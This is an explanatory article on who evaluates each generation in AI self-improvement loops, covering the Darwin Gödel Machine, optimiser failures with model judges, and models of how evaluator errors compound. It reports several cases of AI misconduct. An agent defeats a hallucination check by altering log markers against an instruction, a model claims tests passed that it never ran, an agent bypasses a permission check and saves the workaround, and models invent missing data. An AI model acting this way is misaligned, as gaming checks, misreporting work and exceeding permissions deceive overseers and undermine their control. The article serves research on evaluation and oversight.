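# Who judges each generation when AI systems improve themselves, and which errors of judgement last

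## The improvement loop and the evaluator inside it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to produce a better version of itself, which then helps to produce the next. Some people use the term only when the AI does this without human help. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines it as an "AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", according to *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, a Harvard Gazette interview with the Harvard law and computer science professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain describes a chain of AIs, each creating the next, and asks how anyone knows what counts as "better". That question already arises for much more modest systems than the one in Anthropic's definition.

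Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an improvement loop around a coding agent, which is a language model wrapped in ordinary code that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. They tested the agent on a set of programming tasks and stored its score. Then they gave it its own source code, along with the earlier versions and their results, and told it to find an improvement and implement it. They tested the edited agent on the same tasks. In every round, the best-scoring version so far did the editing.

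Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000 in fees for model access. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent started at 17% and reached 53% in round 14. The first version could only change a file by overwriting all of it, so in one of its edits the agent added tools for changing selected lines. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44%, 27% and 53% in rounds 12, 13 and 14. Bad edits and luck may each explain part of that variation. On a 50-task test, an agent that solves half of all such tasks will score more than seven points above or below 50% about one time in three.

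Every loop of this kind has the same few parts. The *system* is what the developers want to improve, and the *target* is the quality they want more of. The *improver*, which here is the same program as the system, proposes changes. The *evaluator* scores each candidate, and the *promotion rule* determines from the scores whether to keep it. A *generation* is a version that is kept and becomes the starting point for the next round.

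The evaluator is often more than a pass rate. Robeyns and colleagues ranked their agents by a utility formula:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Cost and time are per task, with caps at $10 and 300 seconds, and a timeout halves the result. Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks at $2 and 120 seconds each. Its utility is 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. A second agent solves only 40%, but at $1 and 60 seconds each. Its utility is 0.20 + 0.225 + 0.20 = 0.625, so it ranks higher. That ranking is correct if the developers want a cheap, quick assistant, but wrong if they want as many bugs fixed as possible.

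Promotion rules vary too. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept every version that compiled and could still edit code. They picked each new parent from this archive at random, favouring high scorers and versions with few offspring. Weak versions could so have descendants, and the ancestry of the best agent includes two dips in score. After 80 rounds, that agent solved 50% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent.

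### What one generation passes to the next

Both of these agents passed code to the next generation and did not change the underlying language model. Other loops pass on the model's weights, training data, a memory of past tasks, or even the evaluator.

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training sets the model's weights, the very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, each output the model produces receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. People cannot score millions of outputs by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on human comparisons between answers and let it supply the reward. Preference training works from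 pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its best-known form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts the weights to favour the preferred answer without training a separate reward model. A model judge is a language model or reward model used as an evaluator. Usually, a language model receives a task, an answer and grading instructions, and returns a mark.

The evaluator has a different role in each of these methods. It selects the examples for fine-tuning, supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, and picks the better response in each pair in preference training. In all three, its mistakes end up in the weights, which a reviewer can't read the way they can read a changed line of code or a changed instruction.

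*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on self-improvement methods. It counts a system as self-improving when the system helps produce a better version of itself or its outputs, and an evaluator defines "better". The evaluator can be a test, a person or another model, and each has its own weaknesses.

### Quality, score and error

Let c be a candidate, for instance an edited agent. Its true quality, measured by the target, is u(c). The evaluator reports

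r(c) = u(c) + e(c)

where e(c) is the evaluation error. Nobody in the loop observes u(c) directly. If they could, they would use it and do without the evaluator.

Now take the current version c and a proposed replacement c′. A simple promotion rule keeps c′ if r(c′) is larger than r(c), and the difference between the two scores is

r(c′) − r(c) = [u(c′) − u(c)] + [e(c′) − e(c)]

An error can mislead the rule only if it differs between the two candidates, so its size matters less than one might expect. Robeyns and colleagues tested whether their agent could find where a piece of code defines a name. They blame its low scores on poor data, because some of the names belonged to external libraries that were not installed. If every version fails those items equally, e is the same for all of them and cancels out, so the reported scores are too low but the ranking is still right. The ranking can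 go wrong when a change to the system also changes the evaluator's error, because the score can then rise through the second bracket while the first one shrinks.

### Three things called improvement

"Improvement" can mean a better answer, a better system or a better way of improving systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them.

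Reminding an agent to run the tests before it submits a patch improves only that patch. Adding the reminder to the agent's standing instructions, and keeping it if it helps on separate tasks, improves the system lastingly. Another option is to change how the agent learns, for example by revising the rule that selects which past solutions go into its training data, so that it sees more corrected examples of missed tests. Pu and colleagues also consider changes to the procedure that revises such rules. For example, an agent that used to adjust its selection rule from a count of failures might switch to comparing several candidate rules. They reserve the term recursive self-improvement for systems that also revise this procedure and then use the revised version.

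How long a mistake survives depends on what it affects. Chen and colleagues rank changes made during use by how long they last. A refined answer lasts until the task ends, a temporary adjustment of the weights lasts a session, and changes to an agent's code, tools and skills accumulate indefinitely. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is self-evolving only if it retains its updates, uses them in later work, and does better than the old version under comparable conditions.

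Making a system better does not necessarily make it better at improving systems, though the two are easy to confuse. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent run 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model. As Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop*, the agent found 20 changes that sped up training, and the same changes made a larger model, on which the agent had not run its search, train 11% faster. That gain is lasting, but the agent was no better at running experiments afterwards, because it had been tuning a different, much smaller model.

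Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. In a control run, the original agent did all the editing, so the coding agents could change while the improver stayed the same. Scores rose at first and then levelled off, while the full version kept climbing. This is decent evidence that the edits also made the agents better at editing, but it depends on the stated assumption that a higher score on coding tasks means a greater ability to improve one's own code. The assumption is reasonable, since editing an agent is a coding task, but it does not always hold. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) cites a finding from a related system, HGM, that an agent's current benchmark score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. An evaluator can therefore correctly identify the best current agent and still choose the wrong parent. To address this, HGM rates an agent by estimates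 based on its descendants.

### Why an error in the loop is worse than an error in a report

If a test result in a report is wrong, someone may later find and correct it, and the error leaves the tested system unchanged. Inside an improvement loop, the result determines how the system changes, so an error can push the system in the wrong direction. Wahi (2026) draws this distinction between a wrong number and a wrong direction in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* and gives a good example of it.

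Wahi, an AI research engineer, ran loops in which one language model rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. One of the agents checked contracts for policy violations. Human reviewers had judged the same contracts, and software converted their feedback into an answer key. The software marked a contract as compliant whenever a particular string was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract mislabelled in this way lacked tax clauses that local law required. The agent flagged the omission, but the judge compared its answer with the answer key and scored this correct answer as a false alarm.

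Up to that point the damage was one wrong mark. But the optimiser's task was to remove failures, and it treated the correct flag as a failure, so it deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's instructions. The agent then agreed with the answer key more often but did its job worse.

A single wrong label can make a worse agent score higher. In a hypothetical suite of 20 contracts, the only contract that tests the tax rules has an inverted label. An agent with the rules gets all 20 right, so u = 100%, but the evaluator reports 95%, and e = −5 points. If the rules are deleted, the agent misses the tax problem, so u = 95%, but the evaluator reports 100%, and e = +5 points. The score has risen by 5 points while true quality on the suite has fallen by 5. The loss may be far larger outside the suite, because the agent no longer has its rules for any contract with missing tax clauses.

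The damage is also hard to undo. In the design that Wahi now uses, the loop keeps an edit only if the pass rate on the training cases does not fall. Restoring the tax rules in the example would lower the pass rate from 100% to 95%, so the loop would reject the edit that fixes the agent. More correctly labelled cases would help. With one such contract of the same kind in the suite, the original deletion would leave the pass rate unchanged, which the rule allows. With two, the deletion would lower the pass rate and the loop would reject it.

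The judge in this case correctly applied the answer key it had. The loop's evaluator therefore has to include everything between a candidate's behaviour and its score, including labels, grading instructions, formulas, and the code that reads the results. That code played a part in another of Wahi's cases, in which an optimiser was tuning a judge that rated software from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then returned prose without any ratings. The code that read its output hit an error and silently filled in a 3 for everything. A flat 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The loop promoted the ruined judge, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

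Such faults can go unnoticed in the large amount of computation that testing requires. In one run on a hundred cases, Wahi counted about 45 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) for running the tests, and about 15,000 for diagnosing the failures, drafting an edit and reviewing it.

Wahi concludes that optimisation pushes a system towards its evaluator's errors instead of averaging them out. The evidence is limited for such a strong claim: a single-author field report on one family of models, with suites of 9 to 100 cases, mostly single runs, and internal software that outsiders cannot inspect. The report shows that a loop can turn a clerical error into a lost ability, but gives little evidence of how often this happens. Wahi acknowledges this, reporting that the automatic checks stepped in 13 times across roughly fifty rounds and never had to in the hundred-case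 run. Both errors described here were consistent. The inverted label gave the same wrong answer every time the suite ran, and the faulty parser always filled in a 3. An error that changed direction from round to round would not keep pushing the system the same way, so an error's consistency matters as much as its size.

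## Who judges each new generation

An evaluator's type and origin largely determine whether its errors repeat from round to round. Developers can use six basic types of evaluator, and many real loops combine two or more.

### Six arrangements

The simplest evaluator is a set of rules or tests that a computer can run. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself. Its opponent improved along with it, but the fixed rules of the game determined who won. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 uses software tests. An agent submits a patch, a program runs the tests, and the agent's score is the share of tasks solved.

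People can also judge each round's output afresh. Anthropic trained an early assistant in roughly this way in 2022. People compared answers from recent versions, and about once a week the company used the new comparisons to update its reward model and the assistant. Between updates, the reward model supplied the scores. Chen and colleagues distinguish loops in which a person reviews every change from loops in which the signal is automatic and people only audit the results and control deployment. In nearly all the work they survey, people audit the results rather than review every change.

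A frozen model judge is much cheaper. Developers train or choose a model once, fix its weights and instructions, and let it score every later candidate. OpenAI used this method within a training run for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. The company trained a reward model on human rankings of answers and held it constant while reinforcement learning changed the language model.

Another option is for each generation to judge the next. Version 5 scores the candidates for version 6, and the winner scores the candidates for version 7. OpenAI tested a single step of this process in 2023, when it fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. With some changes to the training method, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks, well above the model that had labelled its examples. The result is encouraging for one step but is only weak evidence about many steps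 in a row.

A system can also judge itself. In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to a question and grades them, and its grades determine the preference pairs used in its next round of training. The same version of the model writes and grades the answers, whereas a predecessor judges a candidate that already differs from it.

Finally, the evaluator can change along with the system. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) keeps one evaluator fixed for a stretch of the search while scoring possible replacements against known answers.

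| Who judges | Is the evaluator fixed? | Do its errors share a source with the system's? | Can the system alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules or executable tests | Yes | Usually not, if the expected answers come from outside the system | Only if it can reach the tests or the records they use |
| Fresh human judgement | No, people and their standards vary | Partly, if the system learned from similar people's judgements | Not directly, but it can influence what people see and believe |
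| Frozen model judge | Yes, until developers replace it | Often, if both models learned from similar data | Not its weights, though the system can learn to exploit its gaps |
| Previous generation | No, it moves up one generation each round | Yes, through whatever the new version inherits | Not in the current round, but the winner becomes the next judge |
| The system itself | No, it changes with each update | Yes, both use the same weights | Yes, any update to the system can change its judgement |
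| Evaluator that changes with the system | No, by design | Depends on the data behind each change | Yes, if its outputs help to train or select the evaluator |

A fixed evaluator can still be inaccurate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluator whose criteria drift from one whose constant bias distorts selection. The paper describes a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, completes its task, and stores the workaround as a reusable skill. An evaluator that rewards completed tasks and ignores permissions will favour that skill in every round, even if its criteria never change.

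Mistakes are harder to catch when the author and the judge share a source of error. A model that has learned a false claim may both write it and mark it as correct. Chen and colleagues note that biases correlate when the author and the judge share weights. Using a different model as the judge removes that link, but two models trained on much the same text may still have learned the same false claims.

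Chen and colleagues also rank evaluators from most to least reliable, starting with proof checkers, then executable tests, model judges, and a system's own confidence in its answers. In the work they survey, the strongest demonstrated self-improvement tends to come from loops that use evaluators near the top of this ranking. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and tasks with good tests may be easier to improve on for other reasons. The most reliable evaluators also cover the fewest tasks. A proof checker can't grade an essay, for example, so developers use model judges despite their faults.

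### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can obtain such proofs for practical agents, because a tool that suits one setup may confuse an agent in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test result.

Their search starts from a single coding agent. It consists of a frozen language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. When a round draws its parent from the archive, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

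w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four such offspring gets w = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 20% but has no offspring gets about 0.047, so it is nearly half as likely to become a parent. This gives the search a way back from an edit that looked good at first but led nowhere.

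In the self-edit, a second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's record of a failed task and the official tests for that task. It then describes one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer, and the parent implements the request in its own code. Answers could leak into the agent if o1 suggested a fix for one specific test. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to avoid such fixes, and they found no sign of memorised answers when they inspected the logs and edits.

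The new agent first attempts ten benchmark tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. Only about half of the new agents could. Those that pass attempt another 50 tasks. If an agent solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts 140 more. The longer tests therefore go to the agents with the best early scores, which are also the scores most likely to include some luck.

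The search produced tools for viewing selected lines and replacing selected text, and a workflow in which the agent attempts a task several times and picks the best result. The full search reached 50% on SWE-bench. In the control run, where the original agent did all the editing, the best score was 39%. It was 23% without the archive, when each edit built on the latest working version. Always choosing the highest scorer as the parent gave 39.7%, which suggests that being able to continue from weaker versions mattered about as much as improving the editor. A full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the much cheaper Polyglot benchmark, where three searches averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

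Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, also allows a check on the size of the gain. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the main search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The improvement is real, but it shrinks from 24 points to 16.5, as one would expect if some of it came from luck or overfitting to those 50 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with a different language model and on a different benchmark. These tests serve as an *audit*, a measurement of the claimed improvement that played no part in choosing the changes. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, the agent from the SWE-bench search solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's share. The agent from the Polyglot search transferred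 less well, solving 24.5% of SWE-bench against the original's 20.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 36.8% of Polyglot, only slightly more than the original's 35.6%. Some of the changes were therefore generally useful, but others helped mainly with the model or tasks used in the original search.

The agents could not edit the archive or the method of choosing parents. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the design by making the procedure that generates new agents editable too. Schmid points out in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that the scoring code still stays outside the part that the system can change. On his blog, he explains that it is kept separate because a score stops being evidence once the agent can edit the evaluator.

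Selecting better parents is separate from designing better tests. HGM, the related system, rates agents by their descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. A real search can only estimate that value from the descendants it has produced so far.

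### A perfect score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without running the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect this, the agent's software added markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for these markers. If they appeared there, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score at most 2 points, with the first point for avoiding invented calls and the rest for using tools throughout.

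Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 with real but partial fixes. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had replaced the marked log entries with a different format, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent tool results, but the checking function no longer had any markers to find.

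Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking function from the agents during self-editing because they found that agents defeated the check more often when they could read it. The agent could still change the records that the function relied on. Its edit looks like a routine change of log format. Whether or not the agent had a strategy for cheating, its version scored higher than the one that had partly fixed the fault.

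### Why a fixed test has a ceiling

Suppose version A of an assistant rates 5 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. A judge who cares only about accuracy replaces it with version B, which rates 6 and 3. The next judge cares only about clarity and replaces B with version C, which rates 4 and 4. Each judge chose the better version by their own standard, yet C is worse than A on both ratings. A fixed rule, such as adding the two ratings, would reject both changes, because A scores 10, B 9 and C 8.

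The main advantage of a fixed test is that it gives "better" the same meaning in every round, so developers can compare the fiftieth version with the first. Apart from measurement noise, a loop that accepts only higher scores can't return to a version it has already rejected as worse.

The same property limits how far the loop can go. If an agent starts by solving 10 tasks in a fixed suite of 50, and each new version must solve more than the last, there can be at most 40 promotions. After an agent scores 50 out of 50, later versions could still be better, but the test could not detect the improvement, so the loop could not select for it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule reflects this by excluding agents with perfect scores from becoming parents. None of its coding agents came near a perfect score, and Zhang and colleagues expect the frozen language model to constrain further progress.

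Faster search does not remove such a limit. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) demonstrates this with small programs and no language model. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs through a tree of seven logic gates. Each gate is an AND, an OR or an XOR, which outputs yes if exactly one of its two inputs is yes. A task specifies the correct output for every combination of inputs, and the checker accepts only a program that matches them all.

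An agent allowed to change all seven gates can produce 3⁷ = 2,187 different programs, each of which solves a different task. Trying the programs blindly took an average of 1,094 checks per task. A second search method, which used every failed check to rule out other candidates, took an average of 10.42, about a hundredth as many. Both methods solved the same 2,187 tasks.

Lu also considers an agent that may change only the four gates closest to the inputs. It can solve only 3⁴ = 81 tasks, whatever search method it uses. For example, it cannot solve a task that requires the output 1 when the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0. The half of the tree that receives only zeros must return 0, because all three operations turn two zeros into a zero. The top gate is fixed as AND, so it also returns 0. To solve this task, the agent would need permission to change the top gate. Here the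 permitted edits set the limit, rather than the checker's scale, but in both cases a better improver can only make fuller use of what the rules allow.

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed external evaluator judges the results, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or the improvement process. Schmid reserves "recursive" for loops that make their own test harder while keeping it resistant to cheating, and he knows of no public system that does this. Replacing the test can let a system improve further, but "better" is then no longer guaranteed to mean the same thing throughout.

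### Nominal and effective evaluators

The *nominal* evaluator is the person or component that officially judges the candidates. The *effective* evaluator is whatever determines which candidates survive. One way to find the effective evaluator is to keep the candidates the same and ask what would have to change for different ones to survive.

A component can help judge candidates even when a diagram doesn't label it as part of the evaluator. Lu proves that developers can move a check from the final checker to the software in front of it without changing which tasks the system can get accepted, provided the check rejects the same records in both places. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive's entry rule requires that an agent can still edit code. This requirement eliminates about half of all candidates, so it is effectively part of the evaluator.

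Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, is harder to classify because both people and models do the judging. People write a list of principles for the model's behaviour. In the first stage, the model answers requests that might elicit harmful replies, uses a principle to criticise its answers, and rewrites them. Developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. The model then produces pairs of answers to such requests, and a language model chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices, together with human comparisons of how helpful other answers are, to train a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning.

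People wrote the principles, but a language model applies them when the method compares answers for harmfulness. Suppose a principle asks for the less harmful answer, and the model treats every refusal as harmless. Refusals will then beat safe and useful answers, even though the principle never called for that. In effect, the model's interpretation of the principles determines which answers win, and the reward model learns to reproduce that interpretation. As long as the reward model doesn't change, it is a frozen model judge.

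The classification depends on who interprets the principles. If each generation applies them to its successor, the previous generation becomes the judge, even if the text stays the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-editing agents could adopt similar principles, but they see a difficulty in getting the agents to keep them. One option they propose is a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

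A similar problem arises when a person reads only an AI-written summary. Suppose a manager decides whether to approve each new version from a report by the current one, which selects the evidence she sees. If two candidates differ only in a fault that the report leaves out, she cannot tell which is better. Her judgement is independent only to the extent that she can check the underlying work, for instance by running the program or examining a random sample of its results.

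Chen and colleagues describe two studies that show why this access matters. In ResearchArena, coding agents carried out research and wrote papers. Automated reviewers that saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers on a par with the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviews that also considered the underlying files, along with a further review by people, showed that this rating was too generous. Some of the reviewers differed as well as the material, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing only the paper. In SciIntegrity-Bench, which puts models in situations where they should admit failure, all seven models invented data when the data they needed were missing, though they differed in whether they disclosed it. A manager with only the report could catch the disclosed cases but would probably miss the others.

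When a system writes its own tests, it is often judging itself, even though the tests are executable. Suppose a shop wants a 10% discount on orders over $100, and the system misreads this as "$100 or more". It writes a function that gives a discount at exactly $100 and a test that expects one, so the function passes. Running the code can expose a crash or an arithmetic slip, but not a misunderstanding that is also in the expected answer. The system can usually rewrite the tests as well.

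Self-written tests do no such harm if the promotion rule doesn't use them. One of the most productive versions in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive added a text-replacement tool and wrote five tests for it, but its place among the possible parents depended on its SWE-bench results. The same is true when later agents use a language model to choose between several attempts at a task. That model is a judge, but it is also part of the candidate, so if it chooses badly, the candidate scores lower on the benchmark's own tests.

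## What makes an evaluation error last

Evaluation errors differ in how they can be removed. A *chance error* varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next and averages to zero. A *bias* shifts scores in the same direction each time, as when a model judge overrates long answers. An *exploitable gap* is a set of bad outputs that the evaluator scores as good and that optimisation can find.

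Chance error shrinks with more measurement. For an agent that solves half its tasks, the typical error is seven points on a 50-task test, 3.5 points with 200 tasks and 0.7 with 5,000. Bias remains however many tasks are added. If a judge adds five points to every long answer, averaging 5,000 of its marks for long answers gives a precise estimate that is still five points too high.

A gap in an evaluator may do no harm until a search finds it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the outputs an improver might propose is worthless but gets full marks. A developer who checks the evaluator on 200 random outputs has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A search that tries ten candidates has a 0.1% chance of hitting the gap, one that tries 10,000 has a 63% chance, and one that tries 100,000 is almost certain to hit it. The worthless output then outscores every legitimate candidate that falls short of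 full marks. Real searches can be faster, because reinforcement learning concentrates the search around any gap it has found. The Darwin Gödel Machine found the gap in its log check after two edits.

Chance error can do lasting damage too. A version may be promoted by luck, especially if it had the best of many noisy scores. Its luck does not carry over to the next test, but the version still becomes the next parent. Whether later rounds undo the damage depends on where later evaluators get their standard.

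### A model of inherited error

A small model, made up here for illustration and not fitted to any data, shows how much this matters. Let x(t) be the system's deviation from the target after t rounds, starting at 0. It could be the number of needless sentences in a typical answer. The evaluator favours answers with a deviation of b(t), and each round moves the system a fraction η of the way there:

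x(t+1) = x(t) + η(b(t) − x(t)), where b(t) = h·x(t) + d

The *inherited share*, h, is the fraction of the system's deviation that its evaluator inherits. The constant d is the new error that the evaluator adds each round.

With d = 1, η = 0.5 and h = 0, the evaluator favours answers that are one sentence too long, whatever the system does, as a frozen judge with a constant bias would. The system approaches that length and stays there. With h = 1 instead, the evaluator favours answers one sentence longer than the system's current ones, so the answers keep getting longer. This could happen if each generation judged the next and treated its own habits as normal.

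Between these two cases, the evaluator inherits part of the system's deviation. With h = 0.9, it favours a deviation of 1 in the first round, and the system moves halfway there, to 0.5. In the second round, the evaluator favours 0.9 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.45, and the system again moves halfway there, to 0.975.

| Inherited share h | Deviation after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
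| 0.9 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 50 | None |
| 1.1 | 6.3 | 1,305 | None |

When h is below 1, the deviation stops changing at x = d/(1 − h), where the evaluator favours exactly what the system already does (x = h·x + d). At h = 1, the evaluator always favours a deviation d larger than the system's, so the deviation grows by ηd per round. When h is above 1, that gap widens as the deviation grows, so the deviation grows faster each round. Gong and colleagues warn that revising an evaluator on outputs it has already selected may reinforce its blind spots, which in this model would mean a larger h.

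The limit does not depend on the speed of learning, η, so slower updates delay the damage without reducing its final size. The limit is hard to see from a short experiment. After ten rounds the deviation is 4.9 with h = 0.99 and 5.0 with h = 1, but the first will level off at 100 while the second will keep growing.

If an error instead pushes the system off target only once, and d is zero from then on, the effect depends on h. With h = 0, the deviation halves each round. With h = 0.9, it shrinks by 5% per round and takes about 14 rounds to halve. With h = 1, it stays forever, because the evaluator now treats the deviation as correct. With h = 1.1, it doubles about every 14 rounds, even without any new error.

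If d is a chance error, drawn afresh each round with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, instead of a constant, the typical deviation settles at about 0.6 for h = 0 and 1.6 for h = 0.9. At h = 1 the deviation follows a random walk, in which each step starts from where the last one ended. Its typical size is then 0.5√t, which is 1.6 after ten rounds and 5 after 100. A constant error of the same size produces a deviation of 50 after 100 rounds, ten times as large, but both deviations grow without limit. When h is above 1, chance errors compound too.

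An *anchor*, a fixed outside reference such as questions with known answers, lowers h. If an evaluator takes 90% of its standard from the current system and 10% from the anchor, h is 0.9 instead of 1, and the deviation is limited to ten times the error added per round. Corrigible systems are those disposed to help their overseer find and correct their errors. The argument that they will lead their successors back towards the target amounts to a claim that h stays below 1.

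The model reduces all faults to one number, while a real evaluator might fully inherit a preference for long answers but barely inherit a factual mistake. It keeps h, d and η constant and changes the system smoothly, while real promotion rules accept or reject whole candidates. Its evaluator has no exploitable gaps, since the error does not depend on how hard the improver searches. The model also ignores the gains from the updates, so it cannot show whether a loop is worth running despite the drift.

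Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a related result for linear regression, where the aim is to estimate an unknown set of coefficients θ*. Their loop starts with an estimate from real data and uses it to generate artificial data. A verifier accepts only the points that roughly agree with its own belief, θ_c. The loop makes a new estimate from the accepted points and starts again. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the verifier's belief is at most

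ρ^(2k) × (initial squared distance) + a sampling term

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The first part shrinks in every round, and the sampling term vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The estimate therefore ends up at θ_c, even if the truth is elsewhere. As in the case h = 0, a fixed bias neither fades nor compounds. A stricter verifier only brings the estimate to the same place faster.

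Without a verifier, the new estimate equals the old one on average, so only sampling noise moves it. That corresponds to h = 1 with chance errors. Yi and colleagues also found that a slightly biased verifier can help at first, because rejecting odd points reduces the noise in the estimate. Later the bias dominates, and the gains level off or reverse. Good results in the first few rounds are therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is unbiased. The proof assumes that one correct set of coefficients exists, which Yi and colleagues acknowledge may not be true of something like natural language.

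### What a trained successor keeps

When a system judges itself or its successor, h depends on what training passes from one model to the next. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how well traits survive this process. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They fine-tuned a language model on a small set of examples that showed one trait. They then had it write new data, trained the next model on that data, and repeated the cycle.

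Roe and colleagues used seven traits: a mystical, gushing tone that they call "bliss", a tendency to give harmful advice, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA, and misanthropy. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each generation's answers to 12 prompts on a scale of 1 to 100 for the strength of the trait, and separately for coherence. They counted a run as amplification if the trait score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points above that of the first, seeded model. They chose this threshold to exceed the run-to-run noise in the judge's scores.

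In the supervised runs, each new model learned to imitate its predecessor's answers to everyday questions about work, health and personal dilemmas. Every cycle restarted from the initial model, so a trait could pass to the next model only through the training data. Most traits faded or stayed about the same. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted at least 20 cycles without getting stronger.

Amplification did occur, but small changes could remove it. Superstitious optimism grew when the seed set had 24 examples and each cycle used 30 or 40 new ones. With 26 seed examples, it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues then repeated some of the settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds. The trait was amplified again in 43 of 170 repeats that kept the original seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained that model. The second figure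 partly reflects an unstable starting point. For hopelessness, adding or removing two seed examples could determine whether the model had the trait at all, and a trait that is absent at the start can't be amplified.

The second regime replaced answers with free-form documents, as a rough stand-in for models that learn from AI-written text on the internet. Each model continued neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition, and the next model trained on the results. Only three of the traits made sense in this format. Across 270 trials, Roe and colleagues found 12 amplifications (4.4%): five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for harmful advice. In one pair of settings, harmful advice grew with 30 documents per cycle but not with 50. Some of the amplifications were more robust than the supervised ones and reappeared under different training settings.

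Preference training gave a very different result. Each cycle treated the newest model's answers as preferred and the initial model's as rejected, which imitates users who always like the latest version better. When each cycle continued from the previous weights, bliss and superstitious optimism grew reliably and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a lot of data per cycle, and its growth stopped after the second cycle.

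The training formula helps to explain the difference. These runs used DPO, which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the model in training and a fixed reference model give to an answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training discourages departures from the reference. In the continuing runs, the reference was the model from the previous cycle. The two models are identical at the start of each cycle, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69, however far earlier cycles have moved the model. The formula therefore restrains movement within each cycle but not the total distance from the initial model. With restarts, every cycle starts from the initial model and uses it as the reference.

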